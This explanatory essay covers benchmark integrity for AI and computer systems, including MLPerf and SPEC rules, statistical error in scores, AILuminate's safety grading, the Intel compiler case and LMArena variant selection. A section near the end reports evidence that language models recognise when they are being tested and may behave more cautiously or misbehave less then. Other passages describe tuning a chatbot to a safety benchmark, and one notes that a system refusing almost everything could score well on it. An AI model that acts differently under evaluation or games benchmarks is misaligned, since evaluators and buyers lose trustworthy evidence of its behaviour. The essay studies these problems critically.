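Under MLPerf's April 2019 draft rules for testing finished models, a result that nobody can replicate is invalid (MLPerf, 2019). All submitters must use the same official program, the load generator (LoadGen), which sends the queries, times the replies, checks the accuracy and calculates the final figure.

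LoadGen picks its queries at random, but from a fixed seed, a starting number that makes a random-number generator produce the same sequence every time. Under the MLPerf submission rules from around version 4.0 onward, the working group's chair distributes the seeds on the Friday before the week of the deadline. All vendors face the same sequence of queries, and they have only a week in which they could adapt a system to it.

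The 2019 MLPerf rules allow runs to differ in the order of arithmetic operations, rounding, and the random order of the inputs. Such numerical effects cause problems in tests of behaviour, but they do little harm in a speed test as long as the accuracy stays above the required minimum.

The rules also set the number of queries by a calculation like the one pollsters use. In one scenario, LoadGen sends queries at fixed intervals, and the system must answer 90% of them within a time limit. MLPerf wanted 99% confidence that the true share was within half a percentage point of 90%, which requires

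2.576² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.005² ≈ 23,900 queries.

It rounded this up to 24,576. At a 99% confidence level, roughly one run in a hundred still looks slightly better than it should, and the drafters knew that a vendor could repeat the test until it got such a run. They called this "very naughty" and asked vendors not to do it.

An MLPerf submission must include a system description with software versions, the summary and detailed logs, the code that connects the system to LoadGen, and instructions for replicating the result. If the submitter converted the model to another number format, it must also supply the conversion code, or the converted model itself if the process doesn't give the same output each time. MLCommons' guide *Submission Generation* instructs submitters to file separate logs for speed, accuracy and compliance tests, and to run a program that checks the folder before they upload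 it.

*Reproducing the AMD MLPerf Inference v6.0 Submission Result* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026), published on 1 April 2026, gives outsiders the commands to rerun AMD's tests for version 6.0 of the inference benchmark. A reader downloads a container (a package with the code and all supporting software), the model and the dataset, then runs the scripts. For the language model Llama 2 70B on a server with eight of AMD's MI355X chips, the sample output shows 103,480 tokens per second when all queries arrive at once. According to the log, that run took about 67 minutes. A second command runs the accuracy test, without which the speed would mean little.

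Anyone with the right server can therefore check the figure in an afternoon. The authors warn that results depend on the specific system, but they don't state how far short a rerun must fall to suggest a problem. Some evidence comes from nine companies, including Dell, Cisco and Oracle, that also entered AMD-based machines. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that their results were within 4% of AMD's own. For comparison, MLPerf's reviewers may let a fault pass if it changes performance by less than 2%. The nine companies are AMD's partners and gain from good figures, but they submitted their own results.

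The largest tests are harder to check because AMD ran them on 87 and 94 MI355X chips, and few outsiders have that many available. Rerunning AMD's container would also repeat any rule violation in its code, so a result could be replicated and still be improper. AMD continues to publish instructions for repeating its results, and its *Posts tagged MLPerf* page lists a similar guide dated 16 November 2026 for its latest training results.

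AILuminate, with its secret prompts and grader, offers outsiders no such check.

### When two scores are really different

For a test with right and wrong answers, the usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error. If a system answers a share p of N questions correctly, then

SE = √(p(1 − p)/N).

The true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score about 95% of the time, assuming the questions are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones.

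Consider two vendors that report 91% and 89% on a benchmark of 500 items. The standard error is 1.28 points for the 91% score and 1.40 for the other. The 95% intervals run from 88.5% to 93.5% and from 86.3% to 91.7%, so they overlap a good deal. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two scores are indistinguishable, and the proper test uses the standard error of the difference:

√(1.28² + 1.40²) ≈ 1.90 points.

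The gap would have to reach 1.96 × 1.90, or about 3.7 points, to be significant at the conventional 5% level. A two-point gap is well short of that. With these success rates, a two-point gap would need about 1,730 items to be significant.

This calculation is needlessly weak if both vendors answered the same questions. A paired comparison uses only the items on which they disagree. The first vendor has 455 correct answers and the second 445, a difference of ten. If the first vendor alone was right on 12 items and the second alone on 2, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.74 points, and the gap is statistically significant. If the split was 40 to 30, the standard error is 1.67 points and the gap could easily be chance. Both splits produce the same headline scores, so a buyer needs the item-by-item results to know which one occurred.

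Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined how much pairing helps in practice across more than 100,000 pairs of models. When each model answers each question once, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score. For the two vendors, that would be about 1.3 points, so their scores would need to differ by roughly 2.6 points. Pairing alone would probably not separate them.

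Combining pairing with repeated runs reduces uncertainty more than either does alone. Wang distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time it is run. Repeated runs reduce only prediction noise, but that is typically the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a programming test of 164 questions, two models that solve about half of them must differ by 11 points to be told apart by the ordinary method. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. If the 500-item test behaved similarly, averaging several runs could well show whether the vendor with 91% is really ahead.

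A developer who averages a hundred runs of one set of questions learns precisely how the model does on those questions, but not whether another set would have been harder. Wang criticises published evaluations that report only the spread between runs, because a reader may mistake a narrow range for certainty about the model's general ability.

A paired comparison also requires the test's operator to release the individual answers, or at least analyse them. For AILuminate's official test, MLCommons gives developers only the final grade report, to protect the prompts. Buyers comparing two AILuminate grades therefore can't make a paired comparison themselves, but MLCommons has the data and could publish the result of such a comparison without revealing any prompts.

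### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Whether the choice of questions should count as a source of uncertainty depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators tend to mix up. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

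If a system gives the same answers every time and gets 455 of 500 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is 91%, with no uncertainty. Its generalised accuracy is known only to lie between about 88.5% and 93.5%, because another 500 questions might have been easier or harder. An advertised score of 91% on a named test is a claim about benchmark accuracy, but a buyer who expects about nine correct answers in ten on its own similar questions is relying on generalised accuracy.

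The simple formula for the standard error suits generalised accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, it gives intervals that are too wide, because it counts differences in difficulty between questions as uncertainty even though the set of questions is fixed. With several runs per question, an evaluator can separate variation within each question from variation between questions and calculate the right interval for either kind of accuracy.

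The publication also tries out a method from other fields, the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the model assumes that

log(P/(1 − P)) = ability − difficulty,

where P is the chance that a given system answers a given question correctly. Each system has its own ability, and the difficulties of the questions are random draws from a wider population. Because all the systems answer the same questions, each one's answers help to estimate how hard the questions are, which in turn makes the estimates of ability more precise.

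Keller and colleagues applied this to 22 leading models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report* announcement shows the results for GPQA-Diamond. The methods gave nearly the same accuracy estimates, but the mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The vendor of the better model in such a pair could truthfully say that it did better on the benchmark, but a buyer would have no good evidence that it would do better on new questions of the same kind.

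The method can also show how tasks with similar average scores differ. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. The penguin questions varied more in difficulty, with some much harder than others, but the models' results on each question were more consistent from run to run. A buyer whose work resembles the penguin task could identify the kinds of question the models get wrong and send those to a person. This would help less with work like the fallacy task.

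The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, such as how difficulty varies across questions. Evaluators can test some of these against the data, but a losing bidder would have more grounds to challenge the result than with a simple average. Generalised accuracy also extends only to questions like those in the benchmark, so a hospital that wants to know how well a model summarises its patient notes would learn little from even the most precise estimate on GPQA-Diamond.

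### AILuminate's grades and the errors of its grader

AILuminate turns a percentage into one of five grades, which raises the question of how often a system gets the wrong one. The score is the share of responses that violate the benchmark's safety standard. For every grade but the highest, MLCommons divides it by the score of the reference system:

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all responses |
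| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference's rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference's rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate |

MLCommons takes the two safest small open models and uses the worse of their scores as the reference rate. When MLCommons launched the benchmark, the systems it tested fell well short of Excellent, the grade it had set as a goal for developers.

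The official test has 12,000 prompts, so 0.1% is 12 responses, and a system with 11 violations earns the top grade. With exactly 12 the grade is unclear, because the technical paper's table gives the limit both as "less than" 0.1% and as "at most" 0.1%. If violations occur independently, a count of 11 has a 95% interval of about 5.5 to 19.7, or a true rate between 0.05% and 0.16%, so the system's true rate could be above the limit. Only a system with five violations or fewer has an interval wholly below the limit. A system whose true rate is exactly 0.1% would get the top grade in 46% of tests, and one with a true rate of 0.15% would get it in about one test in twenty.

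Grades for single hazards have a weaker basis. MLCommons uses the same thresholds for them, but with 1,000 prompts per hazard, 0.1% is a single response. Even a system with no violations in the test for a hazard could have a true violation rate of up to about 0.3%, three times the limit for Excellent.

All of this assumes that the grader is always right, but Ghosh and colleagues name its mistakes as the largest source of error they observed. MLCommons built the ensemble mainly to avoid passing unsafe responses, and as a result it has a high rate of false alarms, in which it marks a safe response as a violation. Even if the grader wrongly flagged only one safe response in 1,000, a perfectly safe chatbot would collect about 12 violations, which could be enough to deny it the top grade, Excellent.

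Missed violations help the vendor. A chatbot with 20 real violations should not get the top grade, but it would if the grader missed half of them and raised no false alarms, because only 10 would be counted. For a buyer, missed violations are worse than false alarms because nothing in the report would reveal them.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that false alarms do less damage to the relative grades because the same grader also judges the reference system. They are partly right, but the errors don't cancel. Suppose the reference has a true violation rate of 1% and a chatbot has 0.4%, which should earn it Very Good. If the grader also flags 1% of safe responses, the measured rates are 1.99% and 1.40%. The ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the grade drops to Good. A chatbot with a true rate of 2% should get Fair, but its measured ratio is just under 1.5, so it gets Good as well. False alarms move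 every system's ratio to the reference closer to 1, which makes good and bad systems look more alike.

MLCommons tells developers that the benchmark has enough prompts to limit the impact of false judgements. More prompts reduce the effect of random mistakes, but they don't help if the grader makes the same kind of mistake throughout, such as treating every mention of a medicine as unsafe advice. Ghosh and colleagues are more cautious and acknowledge that the error band around a result can cover several grades.

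A vendor close to the top grade could ask for people to check the flagged responses, perhaps only a few dozen, and remove the false alarms. Finding missed violations is much more work, because they are scattered among the nearly 12,000 responses that the grader passed. If reviewers read 3,000 of these at random and found no violations, they could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.1% of the passed responses were violations. Since 0.1% is also the limit for Excellent, even this result would not quite prove that the vendor qualified.

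### Averages that hide inconsistent agents

A precise average can still mislead a buyer about how an agent will behave on a particular task. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran 15 models five times on each task in GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. To measure consistency, they took the share p of successful runs on each task, calculated (2p − 1)², and averaged this over all tasks. A task the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0.

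Two agents that both average 60% can be at nearly opposite ends of this scale. An agent that solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time scores 1, while one with a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04. The first agent's owner can find out which tasks fail and give those to staff. The second agent may fail on any request, including one it handled correctly yesterday. The researchers give the example of an airline's agent that, for the same customer under the same policy, approves a refund in three out of five attempts and refuses it in the other two.

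The researchers found low consistency in all the models. Across 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The researchers also used only one scaffold per benchmark and only 26 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks, because the other 24 contained errors. Today's agents may therefore be more consistent, but a vendor who claims this should have results from repeated runs that show it.

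Bjarnason and colleagues report consistency in a form that may be easier for buyers to use. The measure pass@k is the chance that an agent solves a task at least once in k attempts, and pass^k the chance that it succeeds in all k. If an agent solved a task in c out of m runs, then for that task

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of c. An agent that solved a task in 8 of 10 runs has a pass^5 of 56/252, or 22%, but a pass@5 of 100%, since any five of the ten runs include a success.

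Devstral-2, in the scaffold that suited it better, solved 63.5% of the programming tasks on a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five and 15.5% all five times. The at-least-once rate is relevant to a programmer who can run the agent several times and keep the version that passes the tests, while the every-time rate is relevant to a company that lets an agent act alone.

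A vendor that publishes its best run conceals how much scores vary between runs. *SaaS-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark of office work in business software, reports that a Claude Opus model and a Qwen model both scored 0.80 in their best runs on one task. It does not treat Qwen's best score as reproducible, because the model's other runs varied so much. On one task, an agent earned 19 of 28 points in one run and none in the next.

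In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the same group urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of its benchmarking guidance. They do not accept a single run as proof of a reliable capability. They also want claims to depend on how customers will use the agent. A 90% success rate may be fine for an assistant whose work a person checks, but unacceptable for one that issues refunds unsupervised.

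The main obstacle to repeating a result is cost. Five runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at its most expensive setting would cost almost $250,000. A cheaper option is to repeat only a random sample of the tasks. Unlike a single run, this gives some estimate of consistency, though a rougher one than repeating every task.

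## Rules against tuning a system to the benchmark

A repeatable result can still mislead, because a system tuned to a benchmark will get the same high score every time. Benchmark-specific tuning is any change that raises the score without a matching gain in ordinary use. Rule-writers can't forbid all work that raises scores, since a vendor that improves its product should score higher. They have to distinguish tuning from real improvement, preferably in terms that would hold up in a legal dispute with a vendor.

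### General benefit and "benchmark specials"

Vendors who run SPEC's processor benchmarks choose the compiler, the software that translates the benchmarks' source code into instructions for the chip. A better compiler makes the same program run faster on the same machine, and customers can use it too. SPEC (2020) therefore allows optimisations in its CPU 2017 benchmarks as long as they improve performance for a class of programs larger than the benchmark suites. The vendor must also recommend and support them for such programs, and the tester must be able to make a credible public claim that some real applications may benefit. SPEC concedes that it is sometimes hard to distinguish an optimisation that happens to help its benchmarks from one that targets only them.

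SPEC also bars testers from using the names of a benchmark's files, variables or subroutines in their compiler options. Testers must publish a "base" score, for which they compile every program in a suite with the same settings, as a customer with little time for tuning might do. They can add a "peak" score with settings chosen for each program. Buyers can compare the two scores to get some idea of how much the result depends on tuning by hand.

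The TPC adopted its ban after the 1993 dispute over Oracle's database option. Tech Monitor reported that Kim Shanley, the council's chief executive, told members that lax enforcement of the spirit of benchmarking had undermined its credibility. In version 5.11 of its TPC-C benchmark, TPC (2010) still prohibits "benchmark specials", which improve benchmark results but not real-world performance or pricing. It lists questions for deciding whether something is a special:

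- Does the vendor document and support the feature, or does it discourage customers from using it?
- Do restrictions make the feature of little use outside TPC benchmarks?
- Does using it require uncommon sophistication?
- Is the price unusual for the vendor?
- Do customers in the relevant market use it, and how many?

The TPC asks about price because TPC-C results include a cost per transaction, which a vendor could lower with a discount that no ordinary customer would get. A feature doesn't have to fail every question to be judged a benchmark special. The TPC requires only that the clear preponderance of evidence indicate one, and it expressly rejects proof beyond reasonable doubt as too high a standard. Oracle's defence that it had followed the written specification would fail under this clause. The drawback is that a vendor with an unusual but legitimate product can't be sure in advance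 how the TPC will judge it.

### MLPerf's lists of permitted and forbidden changes

MLPerf's rules for testing finished models are more specific. In the April 2019 draft, MLPerf forbids a system to detect the benchmark and behave differently, and forbids submitters to encode any information about the content of the test inputs. It also gives examples of what submitters in the closed division may and may not do, including these:

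| Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Choosing different number formats for different operations | Replacing or supplementing the model's weights (its learned numbers) |
| Removing calculations whose results nobody uses | Discarding weights that are not zero |
| Processing queries out of order, where the scenario allows it | Storing answers for reuse, or merging identical queries |
| Changing the batch size as the load changes | Using knowledge of the query generator to predict lulls and spikes |

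Some of the forbidden techniques are legitimate elsewhere, such as storing answers to common questions, which many online services do. But MLPerf's load generator draws queries at random from a limited library and can draw the same one repeatedly. The 2019 server test for image models required at least 270,336 queries. The ImageNet library has at most 50,000 test pictures, so each would come up more than five times on average. A system that stored its answers would look much faster on the test than in a service whose customers send new pictures.

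MLPerf allows quantisation, which means storing a model's weights in a less precise number format to save time and memory. But the description of the quantisation method must be "much much smaller" than the weights it produces. Otherwise a vendor could retrain the model on the test data and present the new weights as the output of a complicated quantisation method.

Specific bans are easier to apply than the TPC's weighing of evidence, but a vendor can invent a technique that isn't on the list. MLPerf covers part of this gap with a general ban on techniques that speed up a fixed-length experiment but would not work in a long-running service, except in the scenario where all queries arrive at once.

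### The Intel compiler

In February 2024, SPEC added a warning to many CPU 2017 results for machines with Intel processors. The companies that tested the machines had used versions of Intel's oneAPI compiler that contained an optimisation for one benchmark program, xalancbmk, which converts XML documents into HTML and other formats.

According to SPEC's warning, Intel's compiler transformed the Xalan benchmark program "using a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". A compiler normally has to produce instructions that work well for whatever program and data a customer brings. SPEC ruled that the change had "narrow applicability" because it relied on knowledge of the test. The warning gives no technical details of the change. Some customers do run Xalan, but they may have gained little on their own documents because the change also relied on SPEC's data.

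ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares a marked result with one from a later compiler that no longer had the optimisation. The second machine had newer Intel chips with the same number of cores, nearly the same design and higher clock speeds. It was faster on nine of the ten programs but much slower on xalancbmk. The servers differed in other ways, but it is hard to think of a hardware difference that would slow down only that program.

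The optimisation probably had a substantial effect on overall scores. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* quotes an estimate by the website Phoronix that it could raise the overall integer speed score by 9% and the throughput score by around 4%. Each overall score is the geometric mean of ten programs' scores, so one program alone would have to run about 2.4 times as fast (1.09¹⁰) to raise it by 9%, and about 1.5 times as fast to raise it by 4%.

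SPEC (2023) published one of the marked results for a Dell PowerEdge XE8640 server. Its base score is 16.0, and xalancbmk has the highest ratio of the ten programs, at 31.5. Without it, the other nine programs give a score of 14.8. Because SPEC publishes every program's result, a buyer can use this score to compare machines without the disputed program, though it isn't what the server would have scored with an ordinary compiler. The xalancbmk figure is the same in the base and peak results, so requiring common settings for the base score gave no protection. Intel had built the optimisation into the compiler, and the tester didn't have to single out the program.

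SPEC's warning doesn't include a count of the affected results. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) gave the first count, which the site soon raised to over 2,500. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* and TechRadar put it at more than 2,600. The widely quoted figure therefore comes from press counts, which are close to one another. Most of the results were for Intel's fourth-generation Xeon server chips.

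Intel told TechRadar that it respected the committee's decision and was "focused on delivering real world workload performance for our customers". Intel did not dispute the finding in the statement or explain how the optimisation came about.

Under SPEC's policies (2024), the figures in a published result that breaks the rules are to be replaced with "NC", for non-compliant. In the Intel case, SPEC left the figures in place "for historical reference" and announced that it would publish no more results that used the optimisation. The word "invalidated", used in the headlines, is therefore a little too strong. The warning is further down the page than the headline score, so someone who copies the score into a spreadsheet could easily miss it.

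The marked results belong to companies such as Dell and HPE, which may not have known what Intel's compiler did to xalancbmk. The warnings also came late. According to Tom's Hardware, the optimisation was in compiler versions 2022.0 to 2023.0, and Intel had removed it before the warnings appeared. By then many customers must already have bought their servers.

### A measurable test of general benefit

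For its newer CPU 2026 benchmarks, SPEC has a much longer rule on benchmark specials. A method counts as a special if the benchmark's name or another identifying feature triggers it, or if the compiler contains parts of the benchmark's code or data. It also counts if it depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark before compilation. The last test closely matches SPEC's objection to the Intel optimisation.

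A vendor can defend a method by showing that it helps a real program written independently of the benchmark. The vendor runs a section of that program ten times with the method and ten times without it, and the median must improve by more than 1.75%. If the evidence is mixed, or neither side can prove its case, the committee considers less exact signs, such as whether the conditions that trigger the method would reasonably occur in a real program and whether a community compiler has accepted the method. SPEC still lets testers search for the compiler settings that give the best score.

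This rule avoids the need to prove what the compiler's engineers intended. But 1.75% on part of a single program is a low threshold, and a vendor with time to search might find an obscure program that meets it. SPEC partly guards against this by requiring that the program be widely used and not altered to resemble the benchmark, and that the committee be able to inspect the source code and test inputs.

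### Speculative decoding in MLPerf

MLPerf faced a related problem in version 6.0 of its inference benchmark, released in 2026, when it introduced its first standard for speculative decoding. A language model normally needs one full pass through its calculations to produce each token. In speculative decoding, a small component quickly drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The main model keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own. If the checking is done properly, the answers arrive sooner and are as good as they would be without drafting.

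MLCommons permits the technique in one new test, an interactive version of its benchmark for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The 99th-percentile limits are 1.5 seconds for the first token and 15 milliseconds for each later one, or at least 67 tokens per second for a single user. The existing server test allows 80 milliseconds per token, or 12.5 tokens per second.

All submitters must use the drafting component that DeepSeek supplies for the model. It drafts three steps ahead and follows only one candidate at each step. Submitters may not train it further, quantise its weights or otherwise manipulate the acceptance rate, which is the share of drafted tokens that the main model accepts.

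The acceptance rate matters because it largely determines the gain in speed. If every drafted token has the same chance a of being accepted, the main model produces on average

1 + a + a² + a³

tokens per pass. With an acceptance rate of 70% this is 2.53 tokens, and with 90% it is 3.44, or 36% more. A submitter might achieve such an increase by training the drafting component on the test questions and DeepSeek-R1's answers to them. The questions come from datasets such as MATH500 and AIME, which anyone can download. Customers with other questions would get much less benefit.

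MLPerf's usual minimum accuracy requirement would not reveal this, because the main model still determines the answer. Randomizing the order of the queries wouldn't help either, since the component would have learned all the questions. Keeping the component fixed is therefore the simplest protection.

The ban on quantising the drafting component is harder to justify, because quantisation is normal commercial practice and MLPerf allows it for main models. The likely reason is that a quantised component drafts slightly different tokens, so reviewers would have to decide whether a higher acceptance rate was due to luck, ordinary rounding or a conversion fitted to the test. Requiring identical weights avoids that dispute. But a vendor that has developed a better drafting component for all its customers gets no credit for it in this test, and the official result is probably lower than the speed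 those customers would get.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

A vendor can also raise its score without tuning anything, by testing many versions and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million head-to-head contests on the LMArena leaderboard, held between January 2024 and April 2025 and involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that LMArena let some providers test several anonymous variants privately and choose which result to make public. Meta tested 27 variants before the release of Llama 4, and Google tested ten. These counts are estimates, because the researchers identified the variants' owners by asking the models who had trained them.

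Suppose that Meta's 27 variants had been equally good and their scores had differed only by luck. The chance that a single score is less than z standard errors too high is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 27 independent scores, the chance that all of them are is Φ(z)²⁷. Setting this equal to one half gives

Φ(z) = 0.5^(1/27) ≈ 0.975, so z ≈ 1.95.

The best score would therefore be at least 1.95 standard errors too high half the time, and 2.0 standard errors too high on average. The average excess falls to 1.54 standard errors with ten variants and 0.85 with three.

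On a 500-item test where every variant has a true accuracy of 89%, the standard error is 1.4 points. The best of 27 independent results would average about 91.8%, enough to beat an equally good competitor who tested once. If all the variants answer the same questions, their errors are partly correlated and the advantage is smaller. On LMArena, a variant with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of roughly 6 rating points, so the best of 27 would look about 13 points better than it is. Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model by the company Cohere, which received ratings 17 points apart.

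LMArena's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model a provider releases, so a provider cannot simply report its highest test result. They said that any provider could submit more variants, and that choosing the one people like best is a normal way to improve a product. They also objected to the paper's simulations, which treated a provider's variants as draws from the same distribution. They compared this to calling a basketball star's record unfair because he was merely the best of many players.

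The reply is right about variants that really differ. When a score is due to luck, new votes after the release will gradually correct it, as long as the released model is the one the provider tested. The released version of Llama 4 Maverick was not the one tested. But new votes do not correct the score of a variant chosen because it suits voters' taste in tone and layout. A provider can learn a lot about that taste by testing 27 variants, and its customers may want something else.

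Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena needs the large providers to keep submitting models. Singh and colleagues proposed a limit on private variants, such as three per provider, and a ban on withdrawing scores. SPEC has long had a rule with a similar purpose, which requires testers to run each program three times and report the median, or twice and report the slower time. This stops testers from reporting a single lucky run, although they could still repeat the whole procedure until they got a flattering result.

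### Do the bans work for language models?

In MLPerf's closed division the model is fixed, so a submitter can't hide knowledge of the test in the weights. When a benchmark compares language models, the developer submits the weights, and nobody outside the company knows exactly what they were trained on.

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data, may well be accidental. Developers train on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the answers. A rule that depended on intent would not cover accidental contamination. SPEC's 2026 rule would fit better, since it depends on where the information came from and not on why the vendor used it. Accidental contamination misleads a buyer who relies on the score as much as deliberate contamination does, but it would be harsh to punish the developer as if it had cheated.

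Deliberate training on similar tasks is harder to judge. If a developer trains its model on 100,000 new mathematics problems, the model may do better on a mathematics benchmark because it has become better at mathematics. That improvement is legitimate by SPEC's standard of general benefit. But if every one of those problems copies the benchmark's wording, answer format and recurring tricks, much of the gain may disappear outside the test.

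When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture with a large share of LMArena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and is not the leaderboard itself. The result would be ambiguous even without that objection, because the prompts come from real users and the model may have become more useful to people like them.

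SPEC would settle such a question by switching the method off and measuring again. A language model's developer would have to train the model again without the suspect data, which is too expensive for a routine check. A practical substitute is to give the old and new versions of the model fresh questions that test the same skill but come from another source. If the new version gains 12 points on the benchmark and 11 on the fresh questions, the training was useful, but if it gains only 2 on the fresh questions, most of the improvement was specific to the benchmark.

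This comparison can detect only large discrepancies. With 500 questions in each set, the standard error of each gain would be about 1.3 points, so the two gains would have to differ by more than about 3.6 points for the difference to be significant. Computer timings vary far less, so SPEC can use a threshold of 1.75%. The fresh questions must also be equally difficult and remain unknown to the developer, so somebody has to maintain a hidden test set.

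### Models that recognise a test

MLPerf bans benchmark detection, and its drafters presumably had in mind software that an engineer had written to look for the test. A language model may recognise a test without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

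Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and some evidence suggests it can. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the signals inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in certain tests. Ordinary testing may therefore have slightly overstated the model's safety.

The effect on a safety benchmark could be serious. AILuminate's prompts are artificial and come one at a time, without the mistakes, digressions and personal details of a real conversation. A model may easily distinguish them from ordinary use and answer more cautiously than it would answer a customer. Training a model to do this would clearly be benchmark detection. The developer breaks no rule if the behaviour emerges from training unintentionally, but the grade is just as misleading.

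A ban on tuning can't stop a system from answering differently on tests if nobody trained it to do so on purpose. Benchmark operators can make their tests more like real use, and buyers can compare a system's test answers with its answers in a pilot. Neither method is conclusive, because real users ask different questions and seldom ask dangerous ones, so a pilot may have to run for a long time to provide enough cases.

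### AILuminate's advice on practice prompts

MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official prompts hidden but provides a public practice set of the same size. It recommends, but does not require, that developers avoid training on the practice prompts. It says such training would overfit the system to these prompts and make the practice score useless for predicting the official one. It also believes there is "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat.

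That belief is optimistic. Vendors had known for decades that SPEC disliked benchmark-specific optimisations, but Intel's compiler still contained one. Developers face a similar temptation when a safety grade helps them win contracts, particularly if they expect to replace the model within months.

MLCommons also encourages developers to adjust a system to the benchmark repeatedly, using an offline practice test where they can see how the grader classified each response. A developer can read the failures, change the system prompt or a filter, and retest until few failures remain. This is close to training, because the practice prompts shape the system even though its weights stay the same. Some of these changes will make the chatbot safer for everyone, while others will only help it with this style of prompt.

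The hidden prompts protect the official grade against simple memorisation. MLCommons has balanced the hidden and practice sets so that a system should score about the same on both, and a much better practice score would be a warning sign. But both sets come from the same pool, so a chatbot that has learned the typical wording of AILuminate prompts would do well on both, with no gap between the scores to reveal it.

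MLCommons can exclude systems tuned in this way, but it would struggle to detect them without seeing the training data. The advice is probably enough for a developer that wants an honest measure of its own progress, since training on the practice prompts would spoil the measure, but it isn't enough for a buyer. MLCommons could require submitters to declare whether they used the practice prompts for training, for tuning or to choose between versions, and make a false declaration grounds for withdrawing the grade. It could also add a smaller set of hidden prompts, written by people who had never seen the existing pool, and investigate any system that did much worse on them.

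A chatbot could get a top grade on AILuminate by refusing almost everything, because the benchmark does not measure usefulness. MLCommons considers such a system possible but an outlier. A buyer can check for this with little effort by asking the chatbot a few dozen ordinary questions about medicines, kitchen knives or tax.

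## Keeping test questions secret, correct and current

A ban on tuning is hard to enforce against a developer that can read the questions. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites an informal test of GPT-4 on problems from the programming site Codeforces. The model solved all ten older problems and none of the ten recent ones, so it had probably memorised the older ones. A hidden test set guards against this because the operator withholds the questions it uses for official results. But the operator must then send secret questions to other companies' systems and find mistakes in them without help from the public.

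### The life of a hidden prompt

Several outside vendors wrote AILuminate's prompts. MLCommons divided these into the public practice set and the hidden official set, which share no prompts.

In an official test, a cloud service sends the hidden prompts to the chatbot and passes the responses to the private grader, and the developer sees only the grades. MLCommons doesn't share the data it trained the grader on, even with its own members. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* explains that the grader has to be private because a developer with a copy could build it into its product and block every response that the grader would mark as a violation. The chatbot would then get a perfect score even where the grader was wrong.

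The prompts are most exposed during testing. If a vendor hosts its own model, the prompts go to its servers, and if it kept its logs, it would have all 12,000 hidden prompts after one official run. MLCommons asks developers not to record or share prompts, because recorded prompts can easily end up in training data by accident. It has no simple way to check that they comply, but it can limit the damage by replacing prompts in a new release.

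### Does the online practice test use secret prompts?

MLCommons offers four versions of the test, which MLCommons' *Technical Users* page compares:

| Version | Prompts | Grader | May the developer publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, under an open licence | Open-source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, under a practice licence | Open-source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000, under a practice licence | Private | No |
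| Official | 12,000, confidential | Private | Yes |

The page also describes the online practice test as using "a large (approximately 50%) random subset of the full benchmark prompt set". If the "full" set means the 12,000 official prompts, each practice run would expose about 6,000 of them, and the practice and official sets would not be separate.

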